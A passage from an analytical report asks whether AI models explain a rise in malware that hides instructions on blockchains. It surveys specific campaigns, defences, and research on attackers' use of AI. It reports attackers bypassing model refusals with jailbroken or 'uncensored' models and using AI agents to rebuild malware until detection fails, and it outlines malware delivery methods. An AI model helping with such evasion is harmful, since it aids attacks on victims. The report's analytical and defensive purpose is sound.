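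A lower barrier helps people who could not carry out these attacks before, and UNC5342 was already carrying them out in February 2025. The people who run the service on Polygon are evidently professionals too, and a few of them could produce most of the growth in the table. On these numbers, newcomers using AI can explain only a modest part of the headline figure.

UNC5142's disappearance, by contrast, could hide some of the growth among other operators. Suppose it still made about one write a day in the earlier period, as ClearFake's operators roughly did in 2023, and none afterwards. In the first row, the remaining non-state operators would have gone from 1.06 writes a day to 3.7, a rise of about 250%. Newcomers could then account for more of the writes, though the extra writes would still be few.

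Defenders of the AI explanation can reply that skilled groups also gain from AI, perhaps the most. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) supports this. It found that most users on criminal forums ask a model for malware as if typing into a search engine. But VoidLink, which it calls the first documented case of AI producing truly advanced malware, came from a developer with deep security knowledge who gave the AI detailed specifications. North Korean hackers may be working in a similar way. Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) cites TRM Labs' view that the attackers behind two thefts in April 2026, totaling almost $600 million, appear to have used AI to choose targets and design exploits. Investigators widely believe those attackers were linked to North Korea.

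This is a good reply, and it leaves open the possibility that AI raised the volume. But accepting it means giving up the explanation that 채 attributes to Chainalysis, that AI reduced the expertise required. It also makes the claim harder to test. If AI both speeds up experts and lets beginners in, a rise in any group's writes would seem to confirm the claim, and only evidence about how each group works could count against it.

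### What data would settle the matter

Chainalysis could answer some of these questions with records it presumably already has. Every blockchain write carries a date, so the firm could publish monthly counts from January 2024 onwards, divided by campaign and by type of operator. A smooth curve would suggest gradual spread. A rise that begins in spring 2025 would suggest state adoption, takedowns or fees, and one that begins around November would suggest publicity. A rise from late summer would best support the July models as the cause. That rise would consist of many small new campaigns if AI had lowered the skill needed, or more campaigns per established group if AI had mainly added speed.

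Even that series would only improve the evidence from timing. To connect AI to the writes, investigators would have to examine the malware that reads them. Arctic Wolf found more than 22,000 files between February 2025 and February 2026 that matched its detection rules for AI-related malware, some of which contained traces of DeepSeek's models. Researchers could apply similar rules to samples from the 15 or more campaigns that Chainalysis identified. They could then check whether operators whose code shows signs of AI increased their writes much more than operators whose code shows none, who would serve as the comparison group that is now missing. The comparison would be imperfect, since careful programmers can remove the traces and ambitious groups may adopt both AI and blockchains early.

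Showing that open models in particular made the difference would take even more evidence. Investigators cannot tell from traces of DeepSeek in malware whether the malware's author downloaded the weights or used DeepSeek's online service, and when a model runs on a private machine, its developer may have no record of what it did. The clearest evidence would probably be an operator's own computer with the model files and saved prompts still on it.

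## What investigations of individual campaigns found

Direct evidence that an attacker used AI is most likely to come from the companies that take malware apart and study the operation behind it. Their work can also show whether a campaign began before July 2025. The more than 15 campaigns that Chainalysis identified include a North Korean operation against software developers, one that Chainalysis suspects is the work of a group tied to Iran's intelligence ministry, and a criminal service that rents out malware. Other security companies have documented more campaigns, including GlassWorm, whose operators may have used AI to disguise their work.

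### UNC5342's fake job interviews

According to Kojusner and colleagues, UNC5342 finds victims by posing as recruiters from well-known technology or cryptocurrency firms on LinkedIn and job boards. The group has also invented companies, such as BlockNovas LLC and SoftGlideLLC, and given them websites and social media accounts. Once a developer shows interest, the group often moves the conversation to Telegram or Discord. It then sets a coding test that requires the candidate to download files containing malware. In another version, the candidate joins a video interview, sees a fake error message and installs a supposed fix.

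Google's researchers say the campaign aims to raise money for a government under sanctions and to spy on technology companies. Developers are useful targets for both purposes because their computers may hold cryptocurrency and passwords for their employers' systems.

In the version Google described in October 2025, the first program on the victim's computer reads a contract on BNB Smart Chain to retrieve a second program, JADESNOW. JADESNOW searches the transaction history of an Ethereum account controlled by the attackers and finds a third program, INVISIBLEFERRET, which lets them run commands on the computer and copy its files. The malware may then fetch one more component from Ethereum to steal saved passwords, card details and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets and password managers. The stolen data goes to an ordinary server and a private Telegram chat.

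Kojusner and colleagues found it unusual for one group to use two blockchains, and suggested that separate North Korean teams might be running different parts of the operation. Using both also let the operators move the later stage from Ethereum to BNB Smart Chain in one transaction, which lowered their fees and made the campaign harder to analyse.

According to 채, Chainalysis describes a longer route in which an infected device first looks for a pointer on the Tron blockchain and, if that fails, tries Aptos. Both pointers lead to BNB Smart Chain, where the device finds instructions for installing a program that steals browser data, passwords and wallet information.

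Chainalysis says that defenders would have to act on all three blockchains at once to disable this arrangement. Cutting off access to the BNB Smart Chain contract should be enough in the short run, because both pointers lead there. But the operators could then post new pointers on Tron or Aptos, and the devices would follow them to another contract.

Security companies widely support the attribution to North Korea, though Google's report on the blockchain technique does not give the evidence for it. Google uses the prefix "UNC" for an uncategorised cluster, which is activity that analysts believe belongs together but have not matched to an established group. The Hacker News' *North Korean Hackers Use EtherHiding to Hide Malware Inside Blockchain Smart Contracts* lists names that seven other companies use for the same cluster, among them Famous Chollima (CrowdStrike) and DeceptiveDevelopment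 (ESET). Their agreement supports the attribution, but less strongly than eight independent investigations would, because security companies read one another's reports and often study the same malware samples.

A transaction dated 7 February, which Google reproduces from the history of UNC5342's BNB Smart Chain contract, shows that the group's operation started before the Chinese models of July 2025. Google also linked the contract to a June 2025 attack that tampered with packages for React Native Aria and GlueStack, two toolkits for building apps. So the group was already updating its contract regularly, and its malware was probably reaching developers who had never spoken to a fake recruiter. 채 gives no date for the route through Tron and Aptos. If the group added it after July, newer AI models could have helped extend an operation that was already running.

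Kojusner and colleagues do not report any AI-written code in the campaign, but this is only weak evidence that the attackers wrote everything themselves. The JADESNOW code was heavily obfuscated, or deliberately scrambled to make it hard to read, and this can remove the comments and descriptive names that sometimes show that a language model wrote the code. Google's investigation was also about how the malware reached its victims and used the two blockchains, not about who wrote it.

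### Bitcoin payments to a famous address

In the operation that Chainalysis links to Iran, the attackers put information about the route to their server into Bitcoin transactions, according to 채. They sent the transactions to a well-known address historically associated with Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, instead of using contracts or an address of their own. Infected devices check this permanent, public address for the route information. The owner of the address has nothing to do with the attack.

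An address linked to Nakamoto is a clever choice because anyone can send bitcoin to it and the recipient can't refuse. Admirers have long sent small payments to such addresses, so one more attracts little attention. Labelling the address as malicious would be pointless, because the attackers don't own it or need anything from its owner. The account that sends the payments is more useful to investigators, since the operators must control it and fund its fees from somewhere.

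The public address is also a problem for the operators, because other people send payments to it. The malware therefore needs a way to recognise the operators' payments, presumably by the sender or the form of the hidden data. An analyst who captures a copy of the malware can work out the same rule and find the operators' messages in the address's history.

The attribution is less certain than the one for UNC5342. Chainalysis calls the operators a suspected group linked to Iran's intelligence ministry, and 채 repeats this without giving the evidence. The payments alone can't establish the link, because a criminal or another government could send identical ones. Malware that analysts had already tied to the ministry, or fees paid from a wallet with known connections to it, would be stronger evidence, but 채 mentions neither. Chainalysis's figure for the combined share of North Korean and Iranian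 groups depends partly on this attribution, so if the suspicion is wrong, the figure includes some activity by someone else.

The article does not report whom the operation targeted or when it started, so the operation can't be placed before or after July 2025. The article mentions AI only in discussing the overall rise, and reports no AI-written code in this operation or the other two.

### Malware for rent on Polygon

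In the third operation, a Russian-speaking criminal group rents out malware that finds its server through contracts on Polygon, a low-fee blockchain that runs the same kind of smart contract as Ethereum. Besides the single wallet and the separate contracts for different customers, Chainalysis found that related addresses were linked to fraudulent cryptocurrency tokens and to clipboard hijacking, in which a program replaces a cryptocurrency address the victim has copied with the attacker's, so that the victim's next payment goes to the attacker.

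A criminal building this alone would need malware that can find and decode a blockchain record, a contract to hold that record, and a funded wallet to pay for updates. A rental service supplies the difficult parts ready-made. The customer still has to get the malware onto victims' devices and make money from what it steals, but needs to know very little about blockchains or programming.

The Hacker News (2026) describes one such product, Aeternum. Its operator uses a web page to create contracts on Polygon and send orders to one infected device or to all of them. The page writes each order to the blockchain in encrypted form, and the malware reads, decrypts and executes it. The security company Qrator Labs found that one operator can manage several contracts at once, each for a different purpose, such as stealing passwords, hijacking clipboards or mining cryptocurrency on the victim's computer.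 This resembles the structure Chainalysis found, but Chainalysis does not name the Russian-speaking service, and Aeternum may be a separate one.

Aeternum also handles some of the work that would normally require experience. SecurityWeek reports that operators can test their copy of the malware against 37 antivirus engines before they release it. According to Qrator Labs, one dollar's worth of Polygon's currency pays for 100 to 150 commands, and the operator doesn't have to rent a server or register a domain name. The claim that no server is needed is most plausible for clipboard hijacking, where the victim sends money straight to the attacker's wallet, because malware that steals passwords still has to send them somewhere.

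With such products for rent or sale, an increase in unskilled operators would be weak evidence that those operators were using AI.

Aeternum's design also matters for the 440% figure because its operators write to the blockchain with every command, while operators who store only a server address there need to write only when the address changes. Someone who sent nine commands a day would add about as many writes as the entire published increase, at a cost of 6 to 9 cents. It is unclear whether Chainalysis counts Aeternum or how it treats individual commands, but a shift from posting addresses to posting commands could raise the count sharply without more criminals or victims.

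### GlassWorm

GlassWorm fits the timing of the AI explanation better than UNC5342 does. It appeared in October 2025, about three months after the July models, so attackers would have had time to try them. The Hacker News (2025) describes it as a worm, a program that spreads itself, and says it travelled through extensions for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. Koi Security, which discovered and named it, found that it received instructions through the Solana blockchain, with Google Calendar as a fallback.

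The worm spreads by stealing the credentials that developers use to publish software and then, as SecurityWeek reports, using them to tamper with more packages and extensions. Other developers who install those become victims in turn. The malicious code consists of characters that don't show up on screen, so it looks like blank space to someone reviewing the file but can still run.

Truesec's *GlassWorm* dates the first known compromises to 17 October 2025. They affected seven extensions with 35,800 downloads in total. This total is an upper limit on infections through those extensions, because some people download the same file twice or never run it. Two days after the first compromises, ten extensions were still distributing the malware. GlassWorm targeted publishing credentials and 49 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet extension. It also gave the attackers remote access to infected computers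 and used those computers to relay other traffic.

The malware searched Solana for particular transactions and read their memo field, which holds a short note, to find the location of the next program. This was simple compared with getting malicious code into software that thousands of developers trusted, which was also the more valuable step.

In March 2026 the security company Aikido found GlassWorm's invisible code in more than 150 repositories on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. The attackers had surrounded it with harmless changes, such as small bug fixes and documentation edits, in a style that suited each project. Aikido suspected that the attackers had used a large language model, because it thought writing so many tailored changes by hand was not feasible.

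That is better evidence than a coincidence of dates because it concerns particular attackers' work, but it is still an inference from the quantity and style of the text. A patient team could have written the edits by hand, or copied and adapted changes from similar projects. If Aikido was right, the model wrote the edits that disguised the attack, but this doesn't show that it wrote the malware or the blockchain lookup. Nearly any model will write harmless bug fixes on request, including closed models with strong safeguards, so the attackers would not have needed an open-weight model that places no restrictions on malicious code.

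GlassWorm may not be part of the 440% figure. Chainalysis reportedly tracks five major blockchains, and the three operations 채 describes together use five: Tron, Aptos, BNB Smart Chain, Bitcoin and Polygon. If those are the five, the count omits everything GlassWorm wrote to Solana, as well as UNC5342's transactions on Ethereum. Leaving out Ethereum would be surprising, since it is the best-known blockchain for smart contracts, so the actual list may be different. Until Chainalysis names the blockchains and campaigns, GlassWorm, the dead drop operation with the best sign of AI use, can't be connected to the increase that AI is supposed to explain.

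### Blocking and watching the lookups

Internet providers and governments could in theory block all traffic to public blockchains. Chainalysis considers this unrealistic, according to 채, because it would also cut off wallets, exchanges and other legitimate financial services. Attackers could respond by moving to a blockchain that nobody had blocked yet.

A single organisation has more freedom to block the services that relay blockchain lookups. A hospital whose staff don't need cryptocurrency for work, for example, could do so with little disruption. Kojusner and colleagues similarly suggest that administrators use browser policies to block the addresses of blockchain nodes that researchers have linked to attacks. However, these policies only cover the browser, so stopping malware that runs as a separate program requires a block on the whole network.

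Attackers also prepare for such blocks. UNC5342's malware sends its Ethereum lookups to several services at once, so it needs only one of them to respond. Infosecurity Magazine's *DeadLock Ransomware Uses Polygon Smart Contracts For Proxy Rotation* describes the same precaution in DeadLock, a program that locks victims' files for ransom. Unlike most dead drops, DeadLock's contract provides the current address of a relay server, through which the victim and the attackers exchange encrypted messages.

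Raghuprasad recommends watching for unusual blockchain lookups instead of relying on lists of bad domains. Programs normally query a blockchain in a standard message format called JSON-RPC, so a payroll computer that suddenly starts sending such messages is worth investigating. Raghuprasad also advises security teams to examine the memory of suspect devices. The malware may receive its server's address encrypted, but it has to decrypt the address before it can connect, which puts a readable copy in memory.

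This kind of monitoring works worst for the people UNC5342 prefers to attack. A developer at a cryptocurrency company may query several blockchains all day, so a few extra requests from malware would look like normal work. To tell them apart, the security team would have to know which program sent each request and which contract it queried.

Elastic Security Labs' *Credential harvesting that survives takedowns* describes REVSTEALER, a password stealer that keeps backup server addresses in Polygon contracts. If the malware reads them only after losing its main server, monitoring for blockchain requests would miss the infection for as long as that server worked.

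Defenders can also try to stop the infection before any lookup. Kojusner and colleagues advise companies to block downloads of risky file types, install browser updates automatically and tell employees that they will never be asked to update Chrome themselves. These steps protect well against ClearFake, which relied on fake update notices. They would do much less against UNC5342's coding tests, because developers taking a test expect to download and run unfamiliar code. The first malicious program is also often JavaScript inside a software package, which a ban on ordinary Windows program files would not catch. Running tests from strangers on a separate computer with no wallets or work passwords would be more useful.

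Coordinated takedowns remain possible even though nobody can delete the blockchain records. Security Point Break (2026) reports that CrowdStrike, Google and the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security organisation, led an operation in late May 2026 that cut all four of GlassWorm's control channels at once. By then the campaign had poisoned more than 400 packages, extensions and other components. The records on Solana presumably remained, so the defenders must have disrupted something connected to them, perhaps the servers the records pointed to.

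The takedown's success was short-lived. By mid-June, researchers at the security company Socket had found GlassWASM, another set of malicious Visual Studio Code extensions that used Solana to fetch a second program. They tied it to GlassWorm's developer with medium confidence. If they were right, the developer had lost the existing network of infected machines, a serious loss, but could still build another. AI could also speed up rewriting the malware, although Socket's attribution doesn't show how the developer did it.

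### Following the operators' updates

BNB Smart Chain kept a dated record of every version of UNC5342's contract, so Google's researchers could compare them months later. They found that the launcher code stayed the same while the operators kept replacing the program it fetched.

Investigators can also use one contract to find others. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the security company Group-IB connected several DeadLock contracts to a single wallet, which someone had funded shortly before creating them. If the funds came from an exchange that checks its customers' identities, police can ask who withdrew them. Chainalysis similarly used related addresses to connect the Polygon rental service to token scams and clipboard hijacking.

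Investigators can also start from captured malware, since a sample can lead them to another contract, and that contract to another wallet. VMRay, which runs suspicious files in a controlled environment and records what they do, used blockchain activity as a starting point for finding related samples. Its analysts found ClearFake, two other malware families (SharkStealer and ArechClient2), and a campaign that had stored several stages of its code in contracts.

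These links need careful interpretation when attackers share suppliers. Two contracts under the Polygon service's wallet may serve unrelated customers. An investigator who finds AI-written code in one customer's malware cannot assume that the customer produced it.

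## What malware samples and banned accounts show about attackers' use of AI

The companies that investigated blockchain campaigns mostly looked at how the malware worked and who ran it, and seldom at whether AI had helped to write it. Other researchers have studied attackers' use of AI directly. Some have collected malware connected to AI, and the AI developer Anthropic has studied customers it banned for hacking. Attackers have also left servers open to the internet, exposing logs of what they asked a model to do. None of these researchers set out to study dead drops, but their work shows what attackers generally use AI for and how often they choose an open-weight model.

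### A collection of 405 malware samples

*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examines 405 files. Unit 42 took them from its own malware-analysis service, from VirusTotal (a site where people upload suspicious files) and from published research. It deliberately used broad criteria, including any file that AI helped run or that involved AI in its delivery or branding. A program that secretly mined cryptocurrency could qualify just because its filename contained "ChatGPT".

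The researchers then searched for the same files on customers' devices and found 12 of them, or 3%. They also searched the files that customers' firewalls and devices had sent in for analysis and found about 15 to 20. Unit 42 concludes that roughly 97% of the samples existed only in research collections and test environments.

Most of these samples were demonstrations of a technique. Many attacked only the developer's machine or a private network, and were often uploaded only once, by a research organisation. Companies testing their own defences had submitted others, sometimes sending the same file repeatedly during office hours. The collection also included ordinary malware disguised as AI software, such as a fake installer for a popular AI program.

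Seven of the 12 files on customers' devices were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that several researchers believe an AI model partly wrote. Some of the others have a weaker connection to AI. The most widespread file, which reached more than 50 organisations, was a malicious recipe app that Unit 42 classes as a fake AI application. Another was included only because attackers delivered it alongside AI-branded bait. So neither the 405 nor the 12 is a count of malware that AI wrote.

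FunkSec's seven builds in six days, which Unit 42 also treats as a sign of AI help, add little to the other researchers' assessments. A programmer fixing bugs can easily compile that many versions in that time without AI.

All 12 files triggered alerts, and none required a new method of detection. Unit 42 says its company's products blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer. The way the files were found made these results likely, because someone had already identified every file in the collection, which could not include malware that nobody had noticed. The search also relied on each file's hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents. Changing a single byte produces a different hash, so the search would have missed a new build of the same malware.

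The dates are a bigger problem for using the study to judge the Chinese models. Unit 42 published it in August 2026, but its search for malware in real use covered device records from December 2024 to June 2025 and network records from June 2024 to June 2025. Both sets end just before the release of Kimi K2 and the other July 2025 models, so the 3% can't show whether those models made AI-written malware more common.

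Any sample created after June 2025 would also be missing from the records, however widely it later spread. Unit 42 does not say how many such samples there are. One of its examples, ransomware whose payment address leads to the first block of the Bitcoin blockchain, resembles PromptLock, an experimental program that the security company ESET disclosed in August 2025. If the collection contains many files that recent, the 97% partly reflects the cut-off date.

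### Why AI-written code leaves few traces

Malware that consults a model while it runs has to contain a prompt and a way to reach the model, both of which analysts can find. Neither needs to be present if the malware's author used AI only to write the code. Unit 42 makes the same distinction, saying that AI changes how the code is authored, "not how it executes".

Some malware authors are careless, and Axios reports that researchers have found prompts left behind in malware. But compiling a program, which translates it into instructions for the processor, removes telltale comments just as obfuscation does, and an author can ask the model to leave them out. Human-written code can also be mistaken for AI output, because people write neat, well-commented code too.

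The code for a blockchain lookup is especially unlikely to show signs that AI wrote it. It may take only a dozen lines to send a standard request and decode the answer, and programmers have published examples for years. There are few sensible ways to write it, so a model's version could be almost identical to a person's. A collection like Unit 42's would therefore include an AI-written lookup only if something else in the malware pointed to AI.

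### Accounts that Anthropic banned

The developer of a closed model can read attackers' requests, so it doesn't have to guess from the finished code how they used AI. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned from its model Claude between March 2025 and March 2026. This is the study BeInCrypto summarised. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to match against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, so the accounts are not a random sample of Anthropic's banned users, let alone of hackers in general.

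Of the 832 account holders, 574 (69%) used Claude to develop tools for attacks, and 560 of those were developing malware. About 65% wanted help disguising code or data. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others inside a victim's network). Most of the help therefore came during preparation, which is when an attacker would write a dead drop lookup.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points depend on the person's intentions, skill and attempts to avoid detection, with Claude grading skill from the prompts and tools used. Up to 35 more depend on how far the model could help with the request and how the person accessed the model, with coding agents and programmable access scoring highest. The last 30 depend on the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first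 six months to 56% in the second.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to this rise. The percentages are also shares of the accounts studied, so they do not measure how many attackers used Claude. About a third of accounts were above the medium-risk line in one period and just over half in the next, so the line must lie near the middle of the scores. A fairly small increase in a typical score could have moved many accounts across it.

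The changes in technique are harder to attribute to the scoring. Requests for help finding user accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9% between the two periods, and requests for help with automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Requests for help developing attack tools, a broad category that includes malware, fell by 12%. If AI had driven the growth in dead drops mainly by writing their code, one might expect that category to have grown. But the researchers also saw more specialised users building command-and-control systems in the second period, and the overall fall could easily mask a small increase in one kind of tool.

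Anthropic could in principle count requests for dead drops, because the ATT&CK catalogue has an entry for the technique. The entry also covers paste sites and social media, so a total would not show how many requests involved blockchains. Guru and colleagues do not discuss the technique or mention blockchains.

An AI developer that reads every request could still miss this kind of help. Beginners in blockchain programming often write a contract that stores a piece of text and returns it when called, so an attacker who asked Claude only for that would look like a student.

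The study shows that attackers used a closed model to help write malware in many of the months when Chainalysis counted more malicious writes.

### Attackers who used open-weight models

Investigators have identified the AI model used in a few attacks. In one of the earliest examples, Google Threat Intelligence Group found the Russian government hackers known as APT28 using malware called PROMPTSTEAL in June 2025. The malware poses as an image generator, and while the victim types in requests for pictures, it secretly queries a model on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, for commands to steal documents and data. VPNCentral's *Threat Actors Use AI Tools for 30-Minute Domain Compromise in 2025*, which summarises CrowdStrike research, identifies the model as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and calls the malware LAMEHUG, its other name.

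This works a little like a dead drop, because the malware gets its next step from a legitimate service that the attackers don't own. But a model can't give infected devices the address of a server that the attackers rented yesterday, so it can't replace a blockchain record. Also, APT28 was using Qwen2.5 before the stronger models came out in July.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) says that malware of this kind marks "a new operational phase" of AI misuse. Unit 42 found that few AI-related samples reached its customers, but the two findings are compatible because one government group can use a new technique in real operations while the technique remains rare overall.

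Unit 42 described a more detailed case after gaining access to the files of a Chinese-speaking attacker who used the names knaithe and KnYuan. The attacker ran DeepSeek through Hermes Agent, open-source software that lets a model carry out commands, and gave it orders over Telegram. In one session in May 2026, DeepSeek found 84 servers running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and downloaded a published exploit. One server looked vulnerable, but the attack failed because the necessary settings were missing.

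DeepSeek then compared ten families of software and chose n8n, a workflow tool with 25,209 installations exposed to the internet in China. It checked about 40 of them and found three vulnerable versions, but failed again because the forms it needed to attack required a login. Working manually, the same person stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

Unit 42 says the model took minutes to do targeting analysis that would have taken hundreds of hours by hand. That is hard to reconcile with the 40 servers checked, since an ordinary script could have checked them just as fast. Switching to a different product after the first attempt failed is better evidence of what AI added, because a script would switch only if someone had planned for it.

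The attacker used DeepSeek through the company's own online service. The attack therefore did not depend on DeepSeek's published weights, and the company could have monitored the requests and closed the account. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 thinks the attacker settled on DeepSeek because it was the most permissive option.

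Other attackers combine open and closed models. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises a WIRED article about attacks between May and August 2026. One group, working in Spanish and English, used two Claude models and DeepSeek V4 Pro in a campaign against Argentine healthcare and broke into at least 15 organisations. A Claude Code agent directed the steps and another agent carried them out, but Bot Mutiny does not separate DeepSeek's contribution from Claude's. A Chinese-speaking group relied mainly on Claude Opus 4.8 and also used a DeepSeek model. Most of the models used by the four groups were versions of Claude.

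The Taiwanese security company TeamT5 has found hackers using DeepSeek for more explicitly political attacks. According to CybersecAsia, a group called Grimfengxi used it to write exploit code, and another, Teleboyi, used it to gather about 1,000 internet addresses and map companies' domains. A third group attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that TeamT5 believes was DeepSeek. According to OODA Loop's summary of Bloomberg's coverage, the researchers couldn't always identify the model.

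Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports TeamT5's finding that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they started using AI. This comparison is better than Chainalysis's, which measures the change from a model's release date, but it still doesn't prove that AI caused the increase. A group that gets more staff or more ambitious orders may adopt AI and attack more often at the same time. These groups also work for China, whereas Chainalysis attributes most new dead drop activity to North Korea and Iran.

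In all these cases, the tasks that investigators describe are finding targets, writing exploits, breaking in and stealing data, and none is a blockchain lookup. The cases show that capable attackers use Chinese open-weight models. This makes Chainalysis's explanation plausible, but nothing in the cases connects those models to the blockchain writes that Chainalysis counted.

### The blind spot around private models

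Anthropic's records cover only activity on its own service. If a banned customer downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, Anthropic can't see how they use it, and the victim sees only the finished attack.

*Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study by the networking company Cisco's security researchers, Cisco Talos, draws on logs that attackers accidentally exposed. One Spanish-speaking attacker was trying to steal cryptocurrency through small apps inside Telegram. When the first model refused to help, the attacker switched to an "uncensored" one, which then tested the apps for weaknesses. In at least one case, the attacker's AI agent copied a database with records of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets.

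The first model's developer might have seen only a few refused requests and concluded that its safeguards had worked. Cisco Talos does not name the second model. It was probably an altered open-weight model, as uncensored models usually are, but the attacker could have rented access to it instead of running it on a private machine.

Exposed servers and logs are valuable because researchers can study them without a model developer's cooperation. So far, they mostly show attackers using closed models. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) says the attackers in the Talos study mainly used closed models, and CrowdStrike found mostly Claude use. Aaron Walton of the security company Expel told Axios that hackers still tend to prefer Claude and ChatGPT because open models take considerable expertise and computing power to run.

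These collections are also biased, in their case towards closed models. Talos looked for the logs left on a computer by programs such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, which normally use closed models. An attacker who runs a model privately for secrecy is also less likely to leave a server open. The evidence still shows that attackers have not generally abandoned closed models, but it is much too limited to estimate how many use private ones.

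The gap matters most for state-linked groups, which probably made most of the extra malicious writes and can afford the hardware and staff to run a private model. But they don't always choose the secrecy that a private model offers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation, consistent with the group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, that used Claude throughout its work against Ukrainian and European targets. CybersecAsia reports that another group in TeamT5's research, Slime22, used Claude Code after breaking into a Taiwanese technology company.

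### What criminals buy

Activity on criminal markets is another sign of demand for AI tools, though most of the research on it comes from companies that sell protection against cybercrime. *AI-Powered Cybercrime Tools Surge on Dark Web* (Muncaster, 2026) reports findings from Halcyon, which sells defences against ransomware. Halcyon searched 77 Telegram channels, 20 forums and five markets, and found that posts mentioning AI crime tools rose from 38 in December to 1,486 in February.

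That is a rise of more than 3,800%, far above the 440% figure, but a post is even less direct evidence of an attack than a malicious write is. The rise is better evidence of marketing than of use, because one seller can advertise the same product in dozens of channels and automated accounts can repeat the advertisement every day.

According to Muncaster, most of the AI products for sale are stolen accounts and jailbroken services, which are legitimate models whose rules sellers have bypassed. A stolen ChatGPT account costs as little as 10 cents. Sellers also offer retrained models, models without safety limits and models they say they built from scratch.

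Sellers' claims to have built their own criminal AI models are often false. ThreatDown (2026), a security vendor that mapped the sellers' websites, found that most "criminal AI" is a renamed jailbreak of a mainstream model, resold access to a legitimate service, or a scam on the buyer. It describes models that criminals trained themselves as "vanishingly rare". Google Threat Intelligence Group gives the example of Xanthorox, which its sellers present as an independent model but which relies on jailbroken commercial services.

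People who buy AI access from resellers can't be sure which company's model they are using. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude, sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic passwords. An attacker may therefore be wrong about which model wrote their malware.

This trade suggests that criminals want what closed models can do and will pay to get around the controls. It isn't a measure of demand for open-weight models, because anyone can download those for free, including versions that others have already altered. Buying one from a criminal makes sense mainly for someone who can't set it up or has no suitable computer. Open models could therefore be common among attackers and still make up little of the market.

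### Beginners and experienced attackers

Chainalysis's explanation depends partly on AI lowering the skill an attacker needs. Anthropic goes further in its September 2026 report, writing that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". It describes a French-speaking activist who used Claude against European political parties, news organisations and think tanks. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, partly through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress. Anthropic says its examples are the most notable it found and aren't typical, so they show what one person can do with AI, not what most beginners achieve.

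Cisco Talos reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what AI can add. One novice, who apparently already controlled almost 2,000 hacked Android televisions, had a model write software for flooding websites with traffic. But the novice understood little of the code and struggled to change it once the model began to object. Experienced attackers in the same study built automated systems that found previously unknown flaws.

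Separating programming skill from knowledge of how to run an attack reduces the disagreement. Talos describes a bulk-mail operator who understood email filters and delivery rates well but was a weak programmer. With AI, this person built a platform for testing tens of millions of addresses. It worked badly, and the signatures that prove a message is genuine failed throughout the period Talos studied. A French-speaking attacker with similarly uneven skills assembled a list of 9,180 servers and collected data from 54 systems. Both already knew what they wanted to build, and AI did programming they would have struggled to do themselves.

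Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a case in which AI did more than write code. The attacker gave vague instructions, and Claude looked for exposed services, wrote exploits and collected the data. The article argues that the same person could now get similar results from Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs locally. The attacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, however, so the claim about Qwen is a prediction. The less skilled groups that CrowdStrike describes also broke into several targets, including Indonesian government sites, but the attacks in its research exploited ordinary security failures that the victims could have fixed.

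Anthropic's account data seem to support the view that skill matters less than it did. Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between technical skill and the rest of an account's risk score, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation. But the score estimates how much AI could help and how much harm might follow, and doesn't record whether attacks succeeded. Skill is also hard to judge from prompts, because an expert who trusts the model may type the same short, vague request as a beginner.

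Unit 42's *AI, Automation and Attacks*, which draws on interviews with two of the company's threat researchers, concludes that AI has changed the speed and scale of attacks more than the attacks themselves. This fits Chainalysis's count of writes reasonably well, because dead drops are an old technique and the count measures scale.

The evidence that AI designed the exploits used in major cryptocurrency thefts has become weaker. TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) says that the two big April thefts it attributes to North Korea began with deceiving people and involved no new technical exploits, and that nobody has shown that AI generated the exploit code behind the year's largest thefts. Bloomberg had attributed a less cautious view to TRM Labs, that the April attackers appeared to have used AI to design exploits. TRM Labs still thinks AI helps North Korean hackers with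 fake identities, phishing and research on targets. It could help UNC5342's fake recruiters in the same ways.

Experienced groups can also use AI to automate the upkeep of their malware and servers. The Russian operation in Anthropic's report used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild it until they no longer detected it. The operation also automated domain registration and server setup. Anthropic doesn't report that the group used a blockchain, but if UNC5342 automated its server changes in the same way, it could quickly increase the number of malicious writes.

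## What tests of open models show

Logs and banned accounts show which models some attackers chose, while controlled tests give a better idea of what an open-weight model could do for someone running it privately. Two government bodies run many of these tests: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both measure how well a model can attack software and networks, and whether its safeguards interfere. The benchmarks they describe don't include programming a blockchain dead drop, which is far easier than most of the tasks they do include.

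### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

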